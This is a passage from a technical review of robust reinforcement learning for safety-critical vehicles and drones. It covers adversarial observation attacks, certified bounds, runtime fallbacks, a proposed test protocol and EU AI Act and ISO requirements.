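For an input between −1 and 3, the lower line goes down to −0.75, although the unit never outputs less than 0. For an input between −10 and 30, it goes down to −7.5, so the bounds get looser as the uncertainty grows. Once lines have replaced all such units, the lower bound has a simple formula:

$$Q_l(\hat{s},a) = A\hat{s} + \Gamma - \sum_i \epsilon_i\,|A_i|$$

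Here A contains the slopes for action a, and Γ is a constant. The sum is the largest loss of value that errors within the limits could cause. In a pedestrian-avoidance task, the protected agent took 1.85 milliseconds per decision, compared with 0.30 milliseconds for the unprotected agent.

The method also calculates an upper bound on each action's value. The difference between the highest upper bound and the chosen action's lower bound limits how much value the agent can lose by not knowing the true state. This certificate relies on the network's action values, which Everett and colleagues assume are correct, so it doesn't reveal when the network overrates a dangerous action. Korkmaz's tests suggest that networks can overrate actions they reject.

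The certificate also depends on the size of the errors. For sensors with normally distributed errors, Everett and colleagues suggest a limit of two standard deviations, which covers 95 per cent of errors in one measurement. A pedestrian's position has two coordinates. If their errors are independent, both fall within the limit only about 91 per cent of the time, so the certificate doesn't hold on roughly one step in eleven.

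### Pedestrian avoidance at different levels of caution

In the main test, a simulated robot shared its space with one other moving agent, which represented a pedestrian. The robot always moved at 1 metre per second and could only change its heading, by up to 30 degrees either way. It earned 1 point for reaching its goal, lost 0.25 for a collision and got nothing otherwise. Everett and colleagues perturbed only the pedestrian's observed position, using either uniform random noise or a gradient attack.

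Without protection, collisions increased sharply as the noise or the attack grew. Raising the robustness limit reduced collisions under both, most of all when the errors were largest. Reward also rose as the limit increased to about 0.1, but it fell steeply above about 0.2 because the robot became too cautious to reach its goal. In one example with accurate observations, the robot kept farther from the pedestrian as the limit increased, and at a limit of 2.0 it moved away and never reached its goal.

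The robot moved at a constant speed and avoided the pedestrian by steering, so slower movement can't explain the reduction in collisions. This is the clearest evidence in these navigation studies that preparing for the worst case over states can lead to safer decisions. The rule also has a drawback when the sensors are accurate, because it treats accurate and inaccurate readings the same way.

Reward was highest when the limit was close to the attacker's. For random noise, the best limit was lower because random errors seldom reach their maximum. But the setting with the highest reward isn't necessarily the safest. Suppose a higher limit meant that the robot never arrived on four trips, three of which would otherwise have ended in collisions and one in success. The reward would fall by a quarter of a point, despite three fewer collisions.

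Everett and colleagues give two reasons for the excess caution. The first is that the bounds are loose. At a high limit, the lowest value they found for one action by sampling was 0.3, but the calculated bound was 0.16. A slower, more exact calculation chose the same action on more than 99 per cent of steps when the limit was below 0.1, so looseness matters mainly at high limits. The second reason is that detours take the robot into positions it rarely met in training, where its action values are unreliable.

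The same pattern appeared in two other tasks. An agent that balances a pole on a cart scored the maximum of 200 with accurate observations and 105 under attack. A suitable limit restored its score to 200. In Pong, an adversary moved the ball down by up to 7 pixels, and the protected agent did best when its limit matched the true shift.

### Adversaries that aim for collisions

Driving studies more often build the protection into training. *Robust Lane Change Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, from Nanyang Technological University, trains a car to change lanes while an adversary falsifies its observations. The adversary uses Bayesian optimisation, which searches for harmful inputs by trial, without access to the network's internals. The training limits how far these inputs can change the car's policy, much as a smoothness penalty does. The researchers report better performance and robustness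 at three traffic densities.

In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) object to adversaries trained only to lower the agent's reward. A driving reward also depends on factors such as speed and comfort, so an adversary may lower it just by slowing the car. Their adversary receives a reward only for collisions, one point for each. They call this a general-sum game because one player's gain need not equal the other's loss.

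They tested it in SUMO, a traffic simulator, on a left turn across oncoming traffic. The car observes its own speed and heading, as well as the position and movement of the six nearest vehicles. It controls only its acceleration, between −7.6 and 7.6 metres per second squared. At each step, the adversary picks a target acceleration for the car. A gradient search then looks for a small change to the observation that brings the acceleration the car chooses as close to the target as possible. Because the adversary is itself a reinforcement learning agent, it can set up a collision over several steps.

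The car learns under two constraints:

$$E\big[Q^{adv}(o,\pi(o))\big] \le 0.01, \qquad E\big[\|\pi(o)-\pi(o')\|^2\big] \le 0.01$$

Here o is the accurate observation, o′ is the false one, π(o) is the car's action, and $Q^{adv}$ is the adversary's estimate of future collisions. The first constraint requires actions that carry little collision risk when observations are accurate. The second requires the car's action to stay nearly the same when observations are false.

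The first constraint addresses a version of the worry about hazardous actions. Fan and colleagues argue that a car trained with false observations may misread accurate ones. In their example scene, the car accelerates at 7 metres per second squared towards a collision without the constraint and brakes with it. They didn't count collisions with the constraint removed, so the scene doesn't show how common the danger is.

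The table gives the percentage of trips with a collision, then the mean speed in metres per second. SAC-Lagrangian is the SAC counterpart of PPO-Lagrangian. DARRL (2024) trains against an adversary that seeks collisions one step at a time.

| Method | Clean | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.0, 13.11 | 0.6, 13.09 | 64.6, 13.58 | 93.5, 13.36 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0, 13.12 | 1.4, 13.11 | 83.3, 13.56 | 92.3, 12.33 |
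| DARRL | 1.5, 12.78 | 2.5, 12.70 | 42.8, 12.67 | 31.8, 13.08 |
| Fan and colleagues | 0.0, 12.57 | 4.0, 12.53 | 25.5, 12.71 | 12.8, 12.79 |

Their training prevented most of SAC's collisions under the two larger attacks and caused none when observations were accurate. Under the smallest attack, the trained car collided more often than SAC, though results varied by as much between training runs. The researchers claim a success rate at least 27.9 per cent higher than that of earlier methods. This is a relative increase for the two larger attacks, where success rose by 17 to 19 percentage points over DARRL. At ε = 0.01, DARRL succeeded slightly more often.

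The test attacks seem to have been weaker than they could have been. The trained car collided on 25.5 per cent of trips at ε = 0.03 but only 12.8 per cent at 0.05, even though an attacker with the larger limit can use every alteration that the smaller limit allows. Unless the two tests used different copies of the car, the attacker at 0.05 missed alterations that would have caused more collisions, so 12.8 per cent understates the worst case.

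In all four conditions, every trip by the trained car ended in either a completed turn or a collision, so the car did not get its result by not moving. An agent trained with TD3, another standard algorithm, showed signs of this at ε = 0.03. It collided on 45 per cent of trips, fewer than SAC, but it completed only 3 per cent and its mean speed dropped to 8.2 metres per second.

Fan and colleagues also tested random noise, which is closer to a worn sensor, but they measured only how much the car's actions changed. Their car's actions changed by at most 0.15, while DARRL's occasionally changed by more than 0.2. Under small gradient perturbations, TD3 had the steadiest actions of the baselines but did badly against the adversary, so measuring how steady the actions are is a poor substitute for counting collisions.

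### Attacks at a few critical moments

In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, use the same left turn. Their method, criticality-aware robust reinforcement learning, is also called CARRL but is unrelated to Everett and colleagues' bounds. They argue that danger in traffic is concentrated in rare moments, so an adversary that attacks at every step mostly attacks when no collision is possible. Constant attacks also leave the car with little experience of accurate observations and encourage needless caution for the whole trip.

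They therefore allow the adversary to attack on at most 5 of up to 30 steps. The adversary observes the true situation, how many attacks it has left and the action the car is about to take, then decides whether to attack now or wait. In the delivery car example, such an adversary would wait when the gap is 40 metres and give its false reading when the gap is 9 metres.

Such rare attacks produce little training data. The method stores attacked and unattacked steps separately and draws half of each training batch from the attacked ones, although they make up only about a sixth of a full-length trip. It also limits how much the car's action probabilities may change, but only on attacked steps.

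This table again gives the collision percentage and the mean speed:

| Method | Clean | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.0, 12.97 | 82.2, 13.40 | 87.3, 13.44 | 90.0, 13.39 |
| SAC | 10.8, 12.81 | 56.7, 13.03 | 87.0, 13.17 | 90.8, 13.32 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 3.7, 12.68 | 31.8, 12.33 | 50.5, 11.72 | 61.3, 11.42 |
| DARRL | 18.3, 12.73 | 51.8, 12.40 | 57.8, 12.14 | 65.2, 12.00 |
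| Wei and colleagues | 0.0, 10.98 | 3.7, 10.85 | 4.4, 10.91 | 38.7, 11.28 |

The researchers state that their method reduces the collision rate by at least 22.66 per cent in all cases. This figure is the difference in percentage points under the strongest attack, where the collision rate was 61.33 per cent for the best baseline and 38.67 per cent for their method. In relative terms, their method had 37 per cent fewer collisions under that attack and about 90 per cent fewer under the two weaker ones. With accurate observations, neither their method nor PPO had any collisions, so there was no reduction.

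All these attacks came from the kind of adversary that the winning method had trained against, which gave it an advantage over the baselines. The baselines' results also vary a lot between the two studies. DARRL collided on 1.5 per cent of unattacked trips in Fan and colleagues' experiments and 18.3 per cent in Wei and colleagues', so the size of any improvement over it is uncertain.

### Better decisions or slower driving

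Wei and colleagues' car drives about 15 per cent slower than PPO when its observations are accurate. At the maximum deceleration of 7.6 metres per second squared, a car needs 11.1 metres to stop from PPO's average speed and 7.9 metres from the slower car's. That difference of about 3 metres could prevent many collisions whether or not the car makes better decisions. Fan and colleagues' car loses much less speed, driving about 4 per cent slower than SAC on accurate observations (their text gives 2.5 per cent against SAC-Lagrangian, but their own figures come to 4.2).

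Slowness can't be the whole explanation, though. Under the strongest attack in Wei and colleagues' experiments, the SAC-Lagrangian car averaged 11.42 metres per second and collided on 61 per cent of trips, while their own car averaged 11.28 and collided on 39 per cent. These averages don't show when each car slowed down, and a crash cuts a trip short, which can change its average speed. Capping an ordinary agent's speed at 11 metres per second and attacking it in the same way would test the explanation directly, but neither study includes this test.

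The reward may have penalised slow, cautious driving very little. In both studies, the car earns its speed divided by the top speed at each step and loses 1 point for a collision. If a trip ends when the car completes the turn, a slower car earns less per step but for more steps, so its total over a fixed route is nearly the same as a faster car's. Only discounting then favours the faster car. A taxi company that pays for every minute of delay would use a different reward, and the same training might then produce a less cautious car.

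Some cars went faster under attack. PPO's average speed rose from 12.97 to about 13.4 metres per second. The car trained by Wei and colleagues sped up from 10.98 to 11.28 under the strongest attack, which was also when its collisions jumped. This change is small, but much larger than the variation between training runs. The adversary chose observations to produce collisions, and making the car accelerate is an obvious way to do that, so the increase does not show that the car had learned to speed up when in doubt. The studies also don't report the distances that the cars kept from other vehicles, so we can't tell from these figures whether training shortened them.

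### The claim that constant attacks produce reckless drivers

Wei and colleagues also make the most direct claim in the driving studies that training on false observations can make an agent dangerous. They trained a variant of their own agent against an adversary that attacked at every step, and report that both this variant and DARRL were "overly aggressive" in every test, with reckless manoeuvres and more collisions. They attribute this to training with too few accurate observations for the agents to learn normal driving reliably.

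The claim is plausible, and the comparison is close to the right one because the variant differs from the main method in how often the adversary attacked. But the evidence for aggression consists of success and collision rates, and DARRL's speeds don't suggest aggression. It drove slightly slower than PPO on accurate observations and slowed further as the attacks grew, while PPO sped up. A car that is slow on average can still accelerate at the wrong moment, so the collisions are evidence of bad decisions. Telling whether the cars were more willing to take risks or just confused would require a record of what they did on the same ambiguous observations.

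When the adversary attacked at every step, the car trained on rare attacks had a collision rate 26.83 per cent lower than the variant's and a success rate 6.5 per cent lower. If these are percentage points, like most of the paper's other comparisons, the share of its trips that ended with neither a collision nor a completed turn was about 33 points higher than the variant's. Part of its safety advantage under constant attack would then come from failing to finish the turn within the time limit. That is safer than crashing, but a car that stops halfway across a junction is still in danger.

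### Drones with false position data

Drones can learn the positions of nearby aircraft from ADS-B, a radio system in which each aircraft broadcasts its own satellite-derived position. The signals have no encryption or authentication, so an attacker can fake them. *Curriculum-Guided Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for Secure UAV Deconfliction under Observation-Space Attacks* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025) simulates a drone that must reach a target without coming too close to moving obstacles. The agent controls the drone's heading, how strongly the obstacles repel it and how strongly the target attracts it, but does not set its speed directly.

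The researchers first train agents while an adversary controls between 10 and 40 per cent of each action, and keep the agent trained at 10 per cent. They then falsify this agent's observations by a larger amount at each step. To stop it forgetting what it has learned, they keep its value estimates close to those of an "expert" from the previous, milder step. They call the result antifragile, a term for systems that improve under stress.

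The tests used eight obstacles and two kinds of false observation. One came from a strong gradient attack (PGD). The other shifted the drone's reported position by a constant 0.05 units to imitate GPS spoofing. A badly calibrated receiver could produce a similar error. The table shows mean returns and standard deviations. DDPG is a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and adversarial meta-learning trains an agent to adapt quickly to new attacks.

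| Training | PGD, ε = 4 | PGD, ε = 5 | Constant position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DDPG | −52.9 ± 12.4 | −50.6 ± 9.4 | −71.2 ± 8.3 |
| SA-MDP method | −55.7 ± 14.4 | −54.4 ± 13.0 | −363.1 ± 55.1 |
| Adversarial meta-learning | −59.0 ± 10.2 | −59.9 ± 12.2 | −327.8 ± 60.3 |
| Panda and colleagues | −49.4 ± 10.7 | −47.8 ± 8.9 | −60.1 ± 11.4 |

Under the gradient attack, the curriculum's advantage over ordinary DDPG is only about 3 points, well within one standard deviation. The claimed gain of up to 15 per cent was measured under the constant position error. The comparison includes no flights with accurate observations, so it can't show whether the training worsens performance when the sensors work.

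The constant error did far more damage to the two earlier robust methods than to the ordinary agent. The agent trained with the SA-MDP method lost about five times as much as the ordinary one, although the error was tiny next to the drone's protective radius of 1.5 units. This is a warning against assuming that robustness to an attack extends to a steady sensor bias. It doesn't show that the drone flew dangerously, because the return also penalises long routes. Under the gradient attack, the researchers note that these two methods had fewer conflicts but took inefficient paths. (As printed, the reward term meant to penalise entering an obstacle is never negative, presumably a misprint, which is another reason not to treat the return as a measure of safety.)

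Panda and colleagues measure safety by counting conflicts with obstacles and flights without any conflict. They report that the curriculum reduced conflicts by over 30 per cent, and led to more conflict-free flights under both kinds of false observation. Their detailed safety comparison is only with ordinary DDPG, so it is evidence that the whole procedure made the drone safer under attack, but it can't separate the effect of training on false observations from that of the earlier training on disturbed actions.

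### Switching between policies in flight

A drone can also carry several policies and choose between them in flight. Panda and Guo (2025), in *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, trained a set of policies against adversaries that controlled different shares of each action, as in the curriculum study. None of the policies trained on false observations, so the tests measured whether robustness to disturbed actions carries over to false observations.

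The program compares how far false observations shift each policy's action values. The policy with the smallest shift gets a score of 1, and a policy with twice that shift gets 0.5. The program switches between policies using discounted Thompson sampling, which keeps a probability distribution for each policy's score, draws a random number from each and selects the policy with the highest draw. The program therefore uses high-scoring policies most often but still tries the others occasionally. Older scores count for less, so it can switch policies when the attack changes.

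In simulated flights among several obstacles under a gradient attack, switching increased the number of conflict-free flights by about 5 per cent over adversarial training and about 10 per cent over another robust method. Adversarial training also reduced conflicts, and its conflict count varied less between flights than with switching, but it earned less reward. Panda and Guo interpret this as the drone staying safer by taking inefficient routes. Adversarial training thus made the drone more cautious, though the adversary had disturbed its actions during training rather than its observations.

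The switching rule favours policies with stable value estimates, so a policy that rates a near miss as harmless whatever it observes would get a perfect score. Panda and Guo set out to prove that performance improves over time under unfamiliar attacks, but they show only that a lower limit on the return rises as the choice of policy improves. The return itself could stay the same or fall while remaining above that limit.

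### Evidence from physical vehicles

None of these researchers tested their agents on a physical car, drone or robot. Everett and colleagues cite a security test of Tesla's Autopilot by Tencent's Keen Security Lab (2019), in which small changes to the sensor input made a car swerve into another lane. The test shows that false observations can cause hazardous actions outside a simulator. But the lab attacked a finished commercial system and did not compare training with and without false observations, so the result is not evidence of whether such training helps or harms.

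The simulators also leave out an important type of failure, in which the sensors miss a vehicle altogether. Real cameras can do this in fog or glare, as happened in some of the Tesla crashes under investigation. In the left-turn studies, the car always receives the positions and speeds of its nearest neighbours, and the adversary can only make those numbers slightly wrong. Training on such small errors does not prepare an agent for a vehicle that is missing from its observations.

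## Safeguards and tests for safety-critical use

Designers can't train an agent for every sensor error, so they also need ways to stop it from taking risky actions when its inputs are unreliable, and tests for whether it does. Experiments support both capping expected harm during training and choosing actions by the lower bounds on their estimated value. Other safeguards change the agent's objective, prove limits on its behaviour or take control away from it.

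### Penalising disagreement about an action's value

*Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* trains a racing car whose network has ten output branches, or heads. Each head estimates the action values from a different random sample of the car's experience. During training, the car treats disagreement between the heads as risk and subtracts it from the value of an action:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}_k[Q^k(s,a)]$$

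Suppose half the heads estimate the value of holding speed at 75 and the other half at 35. The average is 55 and the variance is 400. With the paper's setting of λ = 0.1, the score drops to 15. If all the heads estimate the value of braking at 40, the car brakes, although holding speed has the higher average.

The adversary adds the same variance term to its own action values, which leads it toward situations with uncertain outcomes. It controls the car for one step after every ten steps the car takes on its own. The car first trains alone for 550,000 steps because it earned no reward when the adversary joined earlier. The penalty for crashing or getting stuck is 2.5 points, far more than the reward for a step of good driving.

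The table shows the average points lost per episode to such catastrophes. Each catastrophe loses the agent 2.5 points, so −2.5 means an average of one catastrophe per episode and −0.1 means one every 25 episodes.

| Training of the ten-headed agent | Undisturbed test | Random actions | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Random actions | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
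| Random actions, variance penalty | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Adversary, variance terms for both | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The variance penalty hardly helped against the adversary when the car had trained on random disturbances. Adding the penalty cut the loss from 1.0 to 0.1 when the car trained against a learned adversary. But that adversary had also been changed to seek risk, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the car's own caution. The penalty affected which experience the car collected during training, but the trained car chooses actions by average value alone.

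These disturbances acted on the controls, and the penalty might help less with a faulty sensor. Disagreement between heads can reveal an unfamiliar situation, but a plausible false reading resembles the training data. If the sensor reads 11 metres when the true gap is 9, heads trained on accurate readings would probably all rate holding speed as best. The variance would stay small even though that action is wrong.

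### Risk-averse training when the dynamics are uncertain

Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add caution to training that already limits the safety cost. Their method takes each recorded movement and imagines five versions of it, each up to 20 per cent larger or smaller. If the delivery car moves from 11 metres to 9, the imagined gaps lie between 8.6 and 9.4. The method sorts the five versions from worst to best and gives version i the weight

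$$w_i = g\left(\tfrac{i}{5}\right) - g\left(\tfrac{i-1}{5}\right), \qquad g(u) = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(u) + 0.75\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The worst version gets about 46 per cent of the weight and the best about 6. The method does this separately for reward and for safety cost. Queeney and Benosman prove that the result is equivalent to preparing for the worst probabilities within a certain set, without having to train an adversary.

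The trained policies were tested on five simulated control tasks with altered physical conditions. "Within the limit" is the share of policies that met the cost limit, across all tasks and conditions.

| Training | Within the limit | Cost relative to standard |
|---|---|---|
| Standard constrained training | 51% | 1.00 |
| Imagined movements, equal weights | 74% | 0.67 |
| Imagined movements, more weight on the worst | 80% | 0.51 |
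| Adversary that disturbs actions | 82% | 0.48 |
| Simulator that varies the tested condition | 76% | 0.72 |
| Simulator that varies a different condition | 55% | 1.02 |

Most of the gain came from considering varied movements, and the extra weight on bad outcomes added another six percentage points. The cautious policies also earned 8 per cent more reward than the standard ones. Training on the wrong kind of variation helped very little, so training on one sensor fault may not protect against another.

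Queeney and Benosman leave observation errors to future work. These errors are a separate problem because, in their formula, a car at a hypothetical gap of 8.6 metres chooses its next action for 8.6 metres. A car with a faulty sensor would choose its action based on the sensor's reading, whatever the actual gap.

In a later paper, *Fuz-RL*, Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026) did apply the method to noisy observations and compared it with PPO-Lagrangian on tasks with a balanced pole and a simulated quadrotor. In the two quadrotor tasks, the rate of constraint violations fell from 0.48 to 0.05 and from 0.13 to 0.06. In the two pole tasks, it fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and rose from 0.40 to 0.49, but both of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

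Wan and colleagues' own method estimates values over ten strengths of random noise and gives poor outcomes extra weight. They added it to three constrained algorithms. Under observation noise, it lowered the violation rate in nine of twelve comparisons and left it unchanged in two. In the other, the violation rate rose from 0.35 to 0.38 and the return rose from 70 to 91.

### Certifying safety over a few decisions

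Tests can't rule out a crash under an alteration that nobody tried. Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, calculate how much an attacker could alter a simulated car's images without being able to cause an accident. One network estimates the positions of nearby vehicles from the image, and another chooses an action from those positions. The certification then has four steps:

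1. Run the car from a known starting point with accurate images. If it reaches an unsafe state, the certified limit is zero.
2. Choose a small limit ε and calculate, at every step, which actions a permitted alteration could trigger.
3. Simulate each of those actions and everything that could follow from it.
4. If no branch reaches an unsafe state, raise ε and repeat. Otherwise, certify the last ε that passed.

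An unsafe state is a collision or a distance of less than one unit from another vehicle. The proof holds for one starting point and for 5, 10 or 15 decisions, and it assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Small alterations to the observations trigger few extra actions, so the search stays manageable. Over 15 decisions, the search covered fewer than one in 100,000 of the possible situations.

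A certificate that counts only collisions can pass an unsafe agent if its horizon is too short. Suppose the delivery car starts 13 metres from an obstacle and its readings can be wrong by 2 metres. It holds speed at 13 metres and at 11, then holds speed again at 9 because of a false reading of 11. It is now 7 metres away and needs 8 to stop, so a crash is unavoidable. A certificate covering only those three decisions would still pass the car because the crash has not happened yet.

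Wu and colleagues tested several kinds of training in motorway, two-way road and motorway exit scenarios. The training altered images by 1/255 to 3/255. Neither ordinary agents nor agents with plain adversarial training earned a meaningful certificate, and adversarial training often also lowered the reward on unaltered images. RADIAL did well in some scenarios and poorly in others. The most consistent results came from combining RADIAL's loss with a second loss that keeps the estimated positions accurate when the image changes.

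This is direct evidence that some training on altered observations improves provable safety, but only for tiny alterations and short stretches of driving. A car without a certificate won't necessarily crash, because the calculated limits can be loose.

### Searching for unsafe inputs

Formal verification can also measure how many inputs lead an agent to an unsafe choice. In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) used a program that bounds the network's outputs with interval arithmetic, as RADIAL does. If the bounds don't show whether the action is safe, the program splits the inputs into smaller ranges and repeats the calculation.

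Corsi and colleagues' simplest agent moves around a grid and must not move towards an obstacle that its sensors report. Its position readings contain random errors of up to half a cell, so they trained it on noisy observations. They trained 25 such agents and tested each for about 120,000 actions without a collision. The verifier nevertheless found that 0.05 to 0.09 per cent of possible inputs led to a forbidden move.

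If the inputs in those tests had been spread evenly over the range, each agent would have made at least 60 forbidden moves. The agents therefore seem to reach their unsafe inputs very rarely in normal operation, but a faulty sensor could produce them at any time. When the researchers started the agents near these inputs, 1.1 to 2.1 per cent of runs ended in a collision. For a robot that navigates by laser distance readings, the collision rate rose from 1 or 2 per cent in ordinary tests to between 17 and 23 per cent near the unsafe inputs.

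Unsafe inputs differed between agents. When other agents started near the unsafe inputs of one navigation agent, their collision rates were only 1 to 3 per cent. The unsafe regions also moved during the last stage of training, so engineers would have to verify every agent separately and repeat the work after each update.

The method has been practical only for small networks, with 8 or 17 inputs in these tasks, and it checks one decision at a time. Larger networks also had a higher share of unsafe inputs. In the navigation task, the average rose from 1.69 per cent for the smallest network to 4.59 per cent for the largest. Corsi and colleagues did not compare agents trained with and without noise. Running their verifier on both kinds of agent would be one of the most direct ways to measure whether training with noise makes an agent more prone to hazardous actions.

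### Fallback actions

Another option is to leave the trained agent unchanged and override its action when danger seems likely. Feng, Rubio-Solis and colleagues (2026) did this in *DUGM-R* with a small robot that moves among people in hospital corridors. After training the main policy, they froze it, recorded 50,000 episodes, and used these to train a separate network to score the risk of a collision within the next four seconds. A recovery policy takes over when the score exceeds 0.634 and keeps control until the score drops to 0.317. In validation, this trigger caught 90 per cent of the dangerous moments and raised a false alarm on about 1 per cent of the others.

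| Test | Successes | Collisions | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, main policy alone | 62 of 90 | 23 | 5 |
| Simulation, with recovery | 69 of 90 | 12 | 9 |
| Physical robot, main policy alone | 19 of 24 | 5 | 0 |
| Physical robot, with recovery | 20 of 24 | 1 | 3 |

Recovery roughly halved the collisions in simulation. The robot's average speed on successful trips rose from 0.117 to 0.138 metres per second, so it was not avoiding collisions by slowing down everywhere. More runs timed out, although all three late runs on the physical robot eventually reached the goal. Collisions on the physical robot fell from five to one, but with only 24 runs per method, part of that drop could be chance.

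The same study shows the benefit of telling an agent how uncertain its information is. The robot marks on a map where it estimates people are heading. When the marks grew with the uncertainty of the estimate, the main policy collided in 25.6 per cent of episodes, compared with 47.8 per cent when the map showed only the best guess. Enlarging every mark by a fixed amount only reduced the rate to 45.6 per cent, so extra clearance alone doesn't explain the improvement.

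The trigger responds to predicted collisions and relies on the same observations as the policy it supervises. If the delivery car's sensor reports 11 metres when the gap is 9, a monitor that receives the same reading has no basis for intervening. An independent sensor would protect against this better than a second network. *SEVI* (2026) adds a separate trigger that hands control to its recovery policy when the network that predicts danger is too uncertain about the proposed action. That should help with unfamiliar inputs, but a believable false reading may still go undetected.

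Fallbacks can also end up choosing most of the agent's actions. In *PA-SaR* (2026), a safety check replaced about 37 per cent of the learned policy's proposed actions in simulated search-and-rescue missions near a fire, and only 30 per cent of missions succeeded. Switching permanently to the backup controller after 40 steps without progress raised success to 40 per cent, but the backup then issued about 65 per cent of all commands.

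These safeguards work only if a safe action exists. Braking is safe for the delivery car at 9 metres but no longer at 7, and a drone can't simply stop its motors. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes in its theory that a safe fallback is available. It also warns that a safety layer can create unjustified confidence in an unvalidated policy.

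### Handing control to a person

A person can use information that the agent lacks, such as a view through the windscreen, but needs time to understand the situation. If a driver needs five seconds to take over, a car moving at 13 metres per second, roughly the speed of the cars in the left-turn studies, travels 65 metres in that time. The system therefore has to request a takeover long before the danger is close, or slow the car before making the request. Early warnings cause more false alarms, and people who get many false alarms tend to stop responding to them.

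Handover also depends on the system detecting that something is wrong. If it detects the problem as late as in the Tesla investigation, the driver has almost no time to react. Feng and colleagues tested an automatic recovery policy rather than a human operator, so their results don't show how well people would cope.

### A test protocol

Experimenters can extend the comparison of matched agents from the start of this reference, some trained on clean observations and some on altered ones, into a full test for safety-critical systems:

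1. Include runs with accurate observations, in case an agent has learned to ignore its sensor.
2. Vary the type of error as well as its size. Random noise, a constant bias, a frozen reading, a blurred image and a missing object can each have different effects, and the strengths should go beyond those used in training.
3. Keep some types of error out of training altogether. Queeney and Benosman's 55 per cent for training on the wrong variation shows how much a familiar test can flatter a method.
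4. Record hazardous actions, collisions and unfinished trips separately from return.
5. Report the worst outcomes as well as the average, and search for failures with learned attackers or a verifier, since random tests missed every unsafe input in Corsi and colleagues' grid task.
6. Run the agent with its fallback on and off, and count the actions it proposes as well as those it carries out. Otherwise, the fallback could hide a policy that has become more reckless.

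Claiming a lower crash rate requires more test trips. After 3,000 trips without a crash, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000 trips, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

Wan and colleagues' results show why return isn't enough to judge safety. In one quadrotor task with noisy observations, the agent with the highest return, 218, had a violation rate of 0.48, while another with a return of 151 had a rate of 0.04. The next table is a hypothetical example of how the same thing could happen when a company trains the delivery car on noisy observations. Each test has 1,000 trips, a crash scores −100, and all trips without a crash in the same test have equal scores.

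| Observations | Ordinary: return | Ordinary: crashes | Noise-trained: return | Noise-trained: crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 100.0 | 0 | 95.0 | 20 |
| Random noise | 88.1 | 10 | 91.1 | 30 |
| Frozen reading (not in training) | 77.6 | 40 | 78.4 | 90 |

If a report gave only the return under degraded sensing, the noise-trained car would look better in both tests. It earns more because it rarely stops for false alarms, but it crashes three times as often under noise and more than twice as often with a frozen reading. Its loss of 5 points in the runs with accurate sensing would be a sign of a problem, but a reader might mistake it for the usual trade-off for robustness.

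The comparison between the two cars also depends on what percentage of the worst trips is averaged. Under noise, the worst 1 per cent average −100 for both cars because all of them are crashes, but the worst 5 per cent average 52 for the ordinary car and −21 for the noise-trained one. Reporting the crash count avoids having to choose a percentage.

### What the law and technical standards require

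Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Providers may use backup and fail-safe plans to achieve this. The article also calls for measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model fail.

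Article 15 does not specify whether robustness means steady performance or few accidents, so the noise-trained car in the table might look like the more robust one. Articles 9 and 14 of the Act fill some of this gap. Article 9 requires providers to identify and reduce risks to health and safety, and to test against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, which could include a limit on crashes. Article 14 requires that a person can interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt.

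These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law moved the dates for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act itself, such as safety components in electricity supply, and the later one to AI in regulated products such as lifts. Cars and drones mostly fall outside Article 15 because they are governed by EU vehicle and aviation law, but the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

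The two international standards most relevant to this problem are for road vehicles. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a sensor performs poorly in glare. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers safety risks from AI components in vehicles. Both scopes are broad enough to include a policy that has learned to discount warnings, but neither mentions that failure specifically. To look for it, a manufacturer would have to add the comparison with an ordinarily trained agent to its own hazard analysis.
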